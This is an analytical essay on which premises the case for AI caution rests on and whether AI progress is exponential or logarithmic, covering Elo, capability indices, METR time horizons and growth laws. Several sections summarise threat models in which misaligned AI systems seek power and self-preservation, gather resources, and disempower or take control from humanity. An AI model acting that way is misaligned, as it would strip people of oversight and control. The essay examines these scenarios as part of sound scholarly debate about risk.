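# Exponential or logarithmic progress toward superintelligence: which premises the case for AI caution depends on

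## What is the argument for AI caution, and what are its premises?

The case for AI caution is that humanity should develop advanced artificial intelligence more slowly, or under tighter restrictions, because systems far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody wanted and achieve them. I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the worry one of its fullest treatments in 2014. Since then, philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have written out different versions of the argument, premise by premise.

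The differences matter because many critics argue that AI progress is gradual or is running into diminishing returns (each added unit of computing power, money or staff yields less improvement than the one before). They conclude that no explosion is coming and nobody needs to slow down. Whether this refutes the case for caution, weakens it or only postpones it depends on what role speed plays in the argument.

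### Superintelligence, misaligned goals, caution

*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work that matters, including science, engineering and strategy. Writers differ on how capable such a system must be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) allows for anything from a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain to one that surpasses all of humanity combined. A lower bar makes it easier to believe that someone will build superintelligence but harder to believe that it could overpower everyone, so an argument that relies on both premises must use the same bar for each.

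The word "superintelligence" also suggests a single quantity called intelligence, which the argument doesn't need. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) propose "supercapability" as a better label, because the argument depends on skill at the many tasks that help in gaining power.

A system has *misaligned goals* if it pursues ends that its makers did not intend and would reject. In this literature, having a goal means only that the system systematically picks actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. It need not feel or want anything, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that only a conscious AI could be a threat as a common misconception. Misalignment is also separate from misuse, where a system does exactly what a malicious person tells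 it to do.

*Caution* means accepting slower or more restricted AI development to lower the chance of catastrophe. Mild measures include audits and conditions on the release of new models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt that might last decades. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) count a ban on research into more powerful AI among four ways in which humanity might survive. Such a ban could cover only systems beyond today's, all machine learning, or, in the most radical variant they consider, artificial computation itself, by outlawing programming languages. Accepting the case for audits does not mean accepting the case for a ban that broad. A small risk can justify a measure with few drawbacks, but a decades-long halt needs much stronger premises.

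There is a further trap in the word, familiar from climate policy. One person says: we don't know what will happen, so let's be cautious and keep our current policies until we know more. Another says: we don't know what will happen and we are already changing the atmosphere fast, so let's be cautious and slow that down until we know more. Both call for caution and they want opposite things. The same happens with AI. For some people the careful course is to leave a useful technology alone until someone demonstrates a danger, and for others it is to hold the technology back until someone demonstrates that it is safe. (The case for caution concerns the second of these.)

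The two camps disagree about who has to produce the evidence. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately try to shift that burden to sceptics by asking them to explain how humanity survives, instead of criticising accounts of how it dies. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a reply to their paper, describes the method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for ways it could be saved. The method exposes assumptions that sceptics tend to leave unstated, but choosing a starting point provides no evidence about AI, and sceptics can reject that starting point without making a mistake.

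### The argument in five steps

Put together from its published versions, the argument runs as follows.

1. Humanity can build superintelligence with means it will have (the Feasibility premise).
2. Progress toward superintelligence is fast, in the strong version exponential or faster (the Pace premise).
3. Such a system may well pursue goals that its makers did not intend and would reject (the Goals premise).
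4. A system with such goals would probably achieve them against human resistance (the Success premise).
5. Caution would lower the risk at an acceptable cost (the Remedy premise, which people usually leave unstated).

Therefore humanity should accept slower or more restricted AI development.

Feasibility is false if scientific barriers permanently keep AI short of superintelligence, which Cappelen and colleagues call a technical plateau. The science might be too hard, or better learning in one system and better planning in another might never add up to general superiority. A missed forecast doesn't refute the premise, since superintelligence that fails to arrive by 2030 could still arrive by 2130. A disaster that ended technological progress would refute it, though Bales and colleagues find little comfort in that.

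Pace is false if progress is slow, so testing it requires a timescale for "slow." *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) counts minutes to a couple of weeks as fast and months to years as slow. On that scale, a climb to superintelligence in which some capability doubled every four months for three years would be both exponential and slow. The strong version of the premise is also easier to falsify than the weak one, because exponential growth requires a constant doubling time. If the doubling time drifted from four months to eight, growth would no longer be strictly exponential, but most people would still consider progress quite fast.

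The Goals premise fails if training reliably produces the goals that developers intend, or if the AI systems worth building have no goals in the relevant sense. It also fails if intelligence brings good values with it, a view that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) connects with Kantian traditions in ethics. The Success premise fails if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, or if being cleverer than everyone else gives less power than the argument assumes.

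The last premise, Remedy, deserves more attention than it gets, because a person can accept all the premises above it and still reject caution. Restrictions might do nothing, since a lasting ban needs worldwide agreement and each party has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. They might also do harm. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) assume that AI does threaten humanity's existence and argue that safety efforts may increase the danger. They use the example of a rock climber who is bound to fall. Roughly, equipment that lets the climber get higher makes the fall worse. This argument applies to measures that keep AI development going by making it look safe enough. It has much less force against a halt, which would keep the climber from getting higher.

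Critics also dispute the part of the premise about cost. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one objection in formal steps: AI endangers humanity's existence only through human frailty; reducing human frailty therefore reduces the risk; people have good reasons to reduce that frailty anyway; so superintelligence scenarios call for few resources of their own. The paper notes that the last step is open to debate, and it does look like the weak one, because ordinary work on human error might be worthwhile in itself and still fall far short of what a superintelligence would require.

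### How published versions differ

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out what she took to be the standard argument before listing the gaps in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) It has three parts, each of them conditional:

- If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed.
- If people build goal-directed superhuman systems, the outcomes those systems favour will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
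- If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The three parts of her argument don't address whether or when anyone will build such systems. Speed comes up only in her support for the third part, which requires at least one of two scenarios to be true. In the first, superhuman AI destroys humanity rapidly, through powerful technology or through an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI in a loop that keeps speeding up). In the second, AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources until they control the future. The argument therefore doesn't need the rapid scenario if the gradual one holds.

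Grace knew of no strong reason to expect AI capability to grow very fast around the human level, and she also had a long list of doubts about goals and power. She still concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, though she saw no way to call it overwhelmingly likely.

AI Impacts, the research project on whose blog Grace published, later made the argument more precise. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* assumes that humanity will develop superhuman AI "at some point", with no date given. It also assumes that nobody takes special action against the risk, because the argument is meant to inform a decision about whether to act. It keeps both the rapid and gradual routes but makes a more modest claim about goals, that *some* superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. AI Impacts mention timing only at the end, noting that whether the problem deserves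 resources depends on how tractable it is, which depends in turn on when it arrives. Timing therefore matters to the Remedy premise even though this version doesn't use it to establish the danger.

Cappelen and colleagues describe their paper as broadly complementary to a stricter argument, published in 2024 by the philosopher Leonard Dung, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Negating any of Dung's premises produces a survival story. He argues that (1) by 2100 humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of disempowering it; (2) if so, humanity will build such AI; (3) if it does, some of that AI will be misaligned; (4) if some is misaligned, some will try to disempower humanity; and (5) if it tries, it will succeed. He counts four of these premises as substantive. The fifth is nearly a tautology, because he defines "capable" so strongly that a capable system succeeds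 whenever it tries. The first premise therefore already includes the claim that such an AI would succeed if it tried, which a reader could miss by taking it as a modest statement about technology.

Dung's second step fills a gap in the five-step argument above, which doesn't explain why humanity will build superintelligence if it can. Dung points to commercial and military incentives, and to the difficulty of coordinating many actors once the necessary ideas and hardware have spread.

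Dung's version of the argument involves the speed of progress in three ways. He cites the rapid advance of recent systems, and the level they have reached, as evidence that the technology is possible this century. He sets the date at 2100, and grants that a later date would make the argument more plausible and an earlier one would make the conclusion more radical. In answering an objection, he also observes that the more discontinuous progress is, the less likely a useful warning becomes. Dung says explicitly that his case doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. It doesn't require superintelligence either, because a system that beats humans in a few domains that confer power, such as hacking, military strategy or scientific research, might be enough.

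Bales and colleagues review two arguments separately. One of them, the problem of power-seeking, consists of four claims. AI systems would seek power because resources and self-preservation help with a wide variety of final goals. They might get it through supercapability, through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people hand it over, as when a military gives an AI control of its drones. This would be catastrophic because the systems would compete with humans for resources and influence. People would deploy such systems anyway because some will dismiss the danger, competitors will hurry, and a system may look safe until it is out in the world. The haste in this last claim is that of developers relative to their safety work, which can occur even when the technology advances slowly.

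The singularity argument, by contrast, includes a claim about timing in every premise and in its conclusion. In the version that Bales and colleagues take from the philosopher David Chalmers, "AI" means a human-level system, "AI+" one that surpasses most humans, and "AI++" one far beyond the human level. The argument is that there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after; so there will be AI++ before too long. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes. Without the timing phrases, the argument is still valid, but it concludes only that there will be AI++, not when. The argument relies on the claim that gains in intelligence yield proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. That claim doesn't specify a speed either, since each gain could take years of trial and error to produce the next.

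Chalmers's conclusion does not mention harm. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* likewise separates the argument from acceleration to singularity from the argument from superintelligence to risk. For Bales and colleagues, the singularity provides "one reason" to expect supercapable systems. It therefore supports the Feasibility premise, though other reasons could support that premise too.

Some versions of the argument make speed an explicit premise. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* lists six conditions that must all hold for a fast catastrophe, in a chain from superintelligence through sufficient knowledge and control to world-shaping impact. A single slow link rules out a fast catastrophe, but a slow one remains possible. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slow catastrophe in which AI-induced damage to economic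 and political structures accumulates until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. This route requires neither a sudden takeover nor a superintelligence.

### Necessary, supporting and dating premises

A premise is *necessary* to an argument if the conclusion no longer follows without it. Feasibility is necessary to the argument from superintelligence. If nobody can ever build a superintelligence, its goals don't matter, and any remaining case for caution has to rest on something else, such as the slow accumulation of damage from less capable systems.

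A *supporting* premise makes the conclusion more probable, but the conclusion keeps some support without it. Grace's rapid route works this way. The chance that misaligned systems succeed is the chance of a rapid rise times the chance of success given a rapid rise, plus the same product for a gradual rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the rise has a 50% chance of being rapid, and that the chance of success is 80% if it is rapid and 40% if it is gradual. The overall chance of success is then 60% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4). Proof that the rise will be gradual would lower this to 40%, removing a third of the risk. How much risk remains depends on the chance of success in the gradual case. A reader who thinks humanity would nearly always win a slow contest should put that chance close to zero, which makes a rapid rise almost necessary to the argument.

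A *dating* premise determines when the conclusion comes true. If superintelligence arrives in 2200, Dung's conclusion as he worded it is false, but the same argument with a later year is unaffected. Cappelen and colleagues use a time frame of a few thousand years, so objections about the supply of training data or the limits of today's language models, which concern the next few decades, do little to weaken their argument.

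A claim's category can change with the conclusion. Speed is necessary for the conclusion that "catastrophe could follow within weeks of superintelligence", but it is at most supporting for the conclusion that "superintelligence would be dangerous". The date matters a great deal for the conclusion that "governments should halt development this year", because a halt has drawbacks from the day it begins and a distant danger leaves time for less drastic measures.

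People often confuse these roles in public debate, partly because opinions about them are correlated. Amadori and colleagues sort expert views into three doctrines. Experts who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and those who expect humanity to lose control of it largely agree about the pace of progress, but disagree about whether anyone can keep such a system under control. Those who expect AI to take over human tasks without overturning civilisation also tend to expect slower progress. A commentator's view on speed therefore predicts their other views fairly well, which makes it easy to conclude that the whole dispute is about speed.

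*Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found ten speakers who argued that because AI progress is narrow and gradual, an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible". Their premise reasonably supports the conclusion that a catastrophe is not imminent. To conclude that it is not credible, they would also have to assume that gradual progress will stop short of dangerous systems or that people will use the extra time well.

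## What does it mean to call AI progress exponential or logarithmic?

A quantity grows *exponentially* if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. It grows *logarithmically* if each equal gain takes a constant multiple of the time or input that the last one took. Both words can describe the same AI models over the same years, though people who argue about AI tend to treat them as opposites, with exponential progress as alarming and logarithmic progress as reassuring. One reason both can apply is that "logarithmic" has three meanings in these arguments, and only one of them implies that progress is slowing down. The other is that capability has no natural unit, so the shape of its curve depends on the scale chosen to measure it.

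### Logarithmic in time, in inputs, or on the page

The sense of "logarithmic" most reassuring to a sceptic is that capability grows as the logarithm of *time*, so progress slows as the years pass. If a field makes some gain between its fifth and tenth years, the next gain of the same size takes until year 20, the next until year 40, and the next until year 80. Someone who believes this about AI, and who thinks superintelligence is many such gains away, has good reason to expect a long wait.

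A separate claim is that capability grows as the logarithm of *inputs*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power ("compute") and data. This is a severe form of diminishing returns, because each further step takes a multiple of the resources the last one took. But how fast capability grows from year to year also depends on how fast the inputs grow.

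Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points of capability, and that developers multiply their compute by five each year.

| Year | Compute | Compute added that year | Capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 14 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 21 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 28 |

The seven points gained in year 4 take 125 times as much added compute as the seven gained in year 1. Returns to compute diminish steeply, but capability still rises in a straight line over time because it grows with the logarithm of compute. Compute after t years is 5^t, and the logarithm of 5^t is t × log 5, a constant times t.

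Capability rises in a straight line only while inputs keep growing fivefold each year. Suppose that after year 4 developers can only add 500 units a year. The next seven points need 3,125 units, which takes five more years, and the seven after that need 15,625, which takes another 25. Capability is then logarithmic in time as well as in inputs. So a sceptic who argues that progress will slow because each gain requires five times the inputs must also argue that limits on money, chips or electricity will keep inputs from growing that fast. Altman saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon, because he held that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

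The remaining meaning concerns only how a chart is drawn. On a *logarithmic scale*, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so 1, 10 and 100 are equally spaced. Exponential growth looks like a straight line on such an axis. A reader who overlooks the axis may mistake the line for steady, modest progress, and a reader who hears that the chart "is logarithmic" may wrongly conclude that the progress is too.

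### One chess engine, three curves

Even with a clear chart, it may be unclear what the vertical axis should measure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the rating system players use to compare their strength. Ord argues that one could equally well report that they have improved exponentially.

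To see why, take the Elo formula. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, and we leave draws aside, A's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

B's chance is whatever is left over, 1 − P. Dividing A's chance by B's gives the odds, and after the common terms cancel this leaves

odds = 10^(D/400).

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1, so adding rating points multiplies the odds. In the underlying Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. A player's Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, adjusted by constants so that the numbers match an older rating system.

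Now imagine an engine that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 Elo points every year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo column rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. The chance of winning gains 41 percentage points in the first eight years, 8 in the next eight and less than 1 in the eight after that. All three columns accurately describe the same engine, so a writer could choose a column to present its progress as steady, explosive or stagnant without saying anything false.

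In chess, there is a case for measuring skill by the odds of winning, because the point of the game is to win. But few people would call an engine with odds of 1,000 to 1 a thousand times better at chess. Choosing a scale is harder for AI in general, because there is no agreed task by which to measure it. Ord notes that overall measures of AI could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another, and he leaves open whether there is a fact about which scale is right.

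### A straight line and a doubling, from the same models

Two widely used measures of AI progress behave much like Elo and the odds. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The index has risen almost linearly, while the time horizon has doubled repeatedly. These trends can both be accurate descriptions of the same progress.

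They are closely related, though. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Raising C by a fixed amount multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. That is the Elo formula again with different constants, and Epoch AI itself makes the comparison with Elo when it explains that the index has no maximum.

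METR's calculation starts from nearly the same equation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the logarithm of a model's odds of succeeding at a task as a − b × log₂(t), where t is the time a human professional needs for the task. The value of a differs from model to model, while b is the same for all models in the paper's baseline version. At the 50% horizon the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(horizon) = a/b, and the horizon is 2^(a/b). If a rises by the same amount every year, the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year, so the same progress appears as a straight line in a plot of a and as an exponential in a plot of the horizon.

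The regular growth over time is still an empirical finding, which Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge. They stress that the calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, so nothing in the mathematics forced the index a to keep climbing. But whether that steady climb is linear or exponential depends on whether we report it in index points or in hours.

Epoch AI offers a rule of thumb for converting one into the other: when the index launched, a gain of about 5 ECI points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. The figures in Ho and colleagues allow a check. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both and keeping the rest for validation, and obtained

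horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58),

with an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. A doubling then needs a gain in C of ln 2 / 3.69, or about 0.19. The published index stretches C so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. On the raw scale these two models lie 0.84 apart for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.68 apart for the October version. One doubling therefore comes to about 4.5 or 5.5 index points, depending on the version, and the rule of 5 sits in between.

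Epoch AI puts the index's rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. At 5 points per doubling of the horizon, this is 2.8 doublings a year, or about sevenfold growth. Over three years at that rate, the index would rise by 42 points, say from 150 to 192, and the horizon would grow about 340-fold, say from one hour to more than eight working weeks. Someone who sees only the index figures will feel rather differently about AI than someone who sees only the horizon figures, although both sets describe the same progress.

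The conversion is rough, and it gets rougher for models further from those it was based on. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) applied the rule to newer OpenAI models and estimated time horizons, at an 80% success rate, of around 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. He compared these with the roughly 15 minutes he read off OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. He grants that the comparison isn't like-for-like. A time horizon depends on the kind of task as well as the model, and the 5-point rule only estimates horizons for the kind of task METR tests.

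### Is either scale the right one?

Hours have a true zero and a fixed unit, and employers already pay for work by the hour, so it is meaningful to say that a system "can do twice as much work unaided". Hours are a stranger measure of ability. A good solver may finish an easy crossword in five minutes and a hard one in an hour, but it doesn't follow that the hard one takes twelve times the ability, because the time people need rises steeply as a task approaches the limit of what they can do. Taking hours literally would also mean that each doubling adds as much as all earlier progress combined. A few months of refinement that doubled an existing system's hours would then count for as much as the whole previous history of computing.

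Taking the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling counts as an equal step, may not solve this. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, letting the data determine how difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time instead of assuming a straight line. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For the AI systems, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore a much easier jump than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The fitted curves also predicted held-out results better than the baseline did. If a system improved at a constant rate, its horizon would seem to grow faster across the flat stretch only because progress was being measured by the logarithm of human time.

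One weakness of the index is that its intervals depend on the logistic function, which Ho and colleagues chose because it is simple and because benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shape. Epoch AI says that going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but a different S-shaped curve would stretch some intervals and shrink others. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's capability. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

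I think the measures are still useful, because they rank models sensibly and give largely the same ranking. But the distances between models depend on convention, and calling progress "exponential" or "linear" is a claim about those distances.

### Small gains in reliability and long tasks

The same ambiguity matters in practice when progress is measured as a percentage. Benchmarks often report the percentage of short problems a model gets right, and the gains become tiny as scores approach 100%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that these gains can hide very rapid growth in the length of task a model can finish.

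Suppose a task consists of many steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of finishing n steps is p^n. To find the 50% horizon, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Gain over the row above | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 9 percentage points | about 69 steps |
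| 99.9% | 0.9 points | about 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | about 6,931 steps |

When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore makes the horizon ten times as long, even though accuracy hardly changes. Sinha and colleagues work out that for the horizon to grow exponentially, doubling in every period, accuracy must show diminishing returns, rising toward 100% by ever smaller amounts.

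Pessimists also use this formula. Sinha and colleagues took their simplifying assumptions from a 2023 talk by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wrote on a slide that language models that produce one word after another are "doomed". If the chance of getting through n steps is p^n, then for any fixed p it shrinks toward zero as the task gets longer. Both this and the optimists' claim are true, because LeCun considers longer tasks for a fixed model, while the optimists consider what happens as the model improves.

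Sinha and colleagues tested how well real models fit the formula, using a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested were almost perfect on the first step, but the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have lasted 69 turns.

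So the assumption of constant accuracy failed, partly because the text that the model had to keep track of grew longer, and partly because earlier errors led to later ones. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on, as though continuing a pattern. Larger models coped better with length but were just as prone to this effect. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show it, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest single-turn sum that a model could get right at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

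Solving the formula for accuracy per step gives about 99.99% and 99.95% for those two results, though the formula is only approximate here for the reasons just given. Any short test would miss this gap of 0.04 percentage points, yet it corresponds to a fivefold difference in task length. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, and their scoring doesn't account for models that notice and fix their mistakes. Falling accuracy makes real horizons shorter than the formula predicts, while self-correction makes them longer. The arithmetic shows that benchmark scores can flatten while horizons grow exponentially, but not that horizons are in fact growing.

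### Growth laws

Some growth is faster than exponential, and logarithmic growth is only one of the slow kinds. Ord classifies growth by how the rate of improvement, dA/dt, depends on the level of capability already reached, A. The table gives five cases from his appendix, leaving out constants, and shows how each looks when we plot log A instead of A.

| Rate of improvement, dA/dt | A over time | log A over time | Infinite in finite time? |
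|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−A) | log t (logarithmic) | log(log t) | No |
| k, a constant | kt (linear) | log t | No |
| A | e^t (exponential) | t | No |
| A × log A | e^(e^t) (double exponential) | e^t | No |
| A² | 1 / (T − t) | −log(T − t) | Yes, at time T |

In the top row, each added unit of A cuts the speed of progress to 1/e, or about 37%, of what it was, so every gain makes the next one harder. With a constant rate, progress is equally fast at every level of capability. When the rate is proportional to A, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, which gives exponential growth. When the rate is proportional to A², it improves four times as fast. If A starts at 1 and T = 1, capability reaches 2 at time 0.5, 4 at time 0.75 and 8 at time 0.875. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so capability doubles infinitely many times before T. Mathematicians call this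 a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity, and treats such a model as a possible description of one stretch of the curve, after which growth follows a different pattern. He also thinks it will be hard for real feedback loops to follow the model, because each round takes some minimum time.

### What survives a change of scale

Taking the logarithm turns most of the laws in the table into slower ones. Double exponential growth becomes exponential, exponential growth becomes linear, and linear growth becomes logarithmic. So the logarithm doesn't preserve those labels or "faster than exponential". It also doesn't preserve "accelerating" or "diminishing returns" when somebody applies them to capability without naming a measure.

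Even the case sceptics favour, in which capability grows logarithmically with time, depends on the scale used to measure capability. Ord gives an example in which the same system improves as 10 × log t on one measure and as t^10 on another. Between year 10 and year 20, the first measure rises by about 7 (using natural logarithms), while the second grows by a factor of 1,024.

The singularity in the last row remains when we switch from A to log A, because if A grows without limit as time T approaches, so does log A, though more slowly. Ord calls two measures "similar" if either one growing without bound implies that the other does too, and shows that if one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one at the same time. A measure with a ceiling can't grow without limit, so it has no singularity even when an unbounded measure does. For example, if the time a system runs between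 mistakes goes to infinity on some date, its percentage correct only reaches 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of task in METR's collection, but the system might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity.

If models stop improving altogether, their scores will also go flat on every scale. But scores that flatten at 99% on one benchmark may have done so only because they can't go much higher, even if the models are still improving.

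Sudden changes of pace are an intermediate case. If the conversion between two scales is smooth, a sharp bend in one curve appears at the same date in the other, and the slope changes there by the same proportion, though a gradual bend can vanish. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar pattern for 2024. The index's rise became 90% faster in April, and the rise in METR's horizon became 40% faster in October. The match is only rough, since an exact conversion would have produced the same date and percentage for both. If the newer tests in both collections separate recent models more sharply than the older tests did, part of the bend comes from the tests.

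The inputs to AI progress, such as compute, money and electricity, have true zeros and fixed units, so "spending doubled" means the same to everyone. A claim that some capability grew logarithmically in compute is therefore at least clear about compute, even if it isn't clear about capability.

The year in which a system first carries out a month-long software project unaided is the same whether we score the system in points, hours or odds. We can therefore state the Pace premise as the number of years between two named abilities, such as doing a researcher's week of work unaided and outperforming the best researchers at everything they do. People can then argue about the premise without first agreeing on a unit.

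## Can superintelligence be built at all?

Estimating how many years away superintelligence is makes sense only if machines can reach it. No superintelligence exists to prove this Feasibility premise, so its defenders argue from what they know about computers, brains and past AI systems that there is no reason progress must stop at the human level. Sceptics answer that "smarter than humans" is a confused phrase, that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much, or that some problems are too hard for any mind.

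How capable a machine must be to count as superintelligent depends on the definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets an unusually high bar. It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do the work perhaps ten times faster. A system that matched human experts in every field would fall short. Outperforming the best individuals is a lower bar, and an argument that machines can't reach the higher one may not apply to it.

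### Why progress might pass the human level

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence research, argues in *The Problem* that human brains are a poor guide to what is possible. Evolution didn't optimise them for science, and most people can barely multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. Anatomy also limited the size of a baby's brain, because a wider birth canal would have made it harder to walk upright. Engineers, by contrast, can sometimes get ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

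MIRI add that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because imitating one neuron may take a great many transistor operations. But the difference suggests that thinking could be much faster than it is in human brains.

The ability to copy AI systems may matter more than their speed. Unlike a human expert, a program can be duplicated along with everything it has learned. Even if individual AI systems never get past the level of a competent human researcher, their owners could run millions of them, each working much faster than a person. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, but they leave open which problems such a group could solve. Human organisations gain a lot from having members who know different things, and a million copies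 of one program might all get stuck at the same point.

Machines spent almost no time at the human level in the game of Go, or in predicting the structure of proteins. In Go, AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing to the strongest. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, which started with no knowledge of the game and far surpassed every human player after three days, without seeing a single human game. But unlike most work, Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play against itself and learn from the result.

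There is also a theoretical argument. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, defined the intelligence of an agent π as its average performance over all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

intelligence(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every such environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe gets 1/1,024 of the weight, so simple environments count for more. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and they get closer with more computing power. Human-level intelligence is not a special point on this scale. However, the crudest approximations need rapidly growing amounts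 of compute for each further improvement of the same size, so the theory gives no practical recipe. It makes it implausible that the concept of intelligence itself sets a ceiling, but leaves open what people can build with the resources they have.

### Is "smarter than humans" a confused idea?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is wrong to picture intelligence as a single scale. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. Nobody can do it, because these animals are good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could. Kelly concludes that minds differ in kind along many dimensions, and that future AI will be alien to us but not superior.

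He is right that a ranking often depends on what we choose to count. Suppose system A scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in negotiation, while system B scores 4 and 8. Which one is smarter depends on how much weight mathematics gets. (The Legg–Hutter formula also has to pick weights.) But a system that scores 10 and 9 beats both under any weights. The Feasibility premise requires only this kind of superiority across nearly all the work that matters, whether or not the system thinks like a human.

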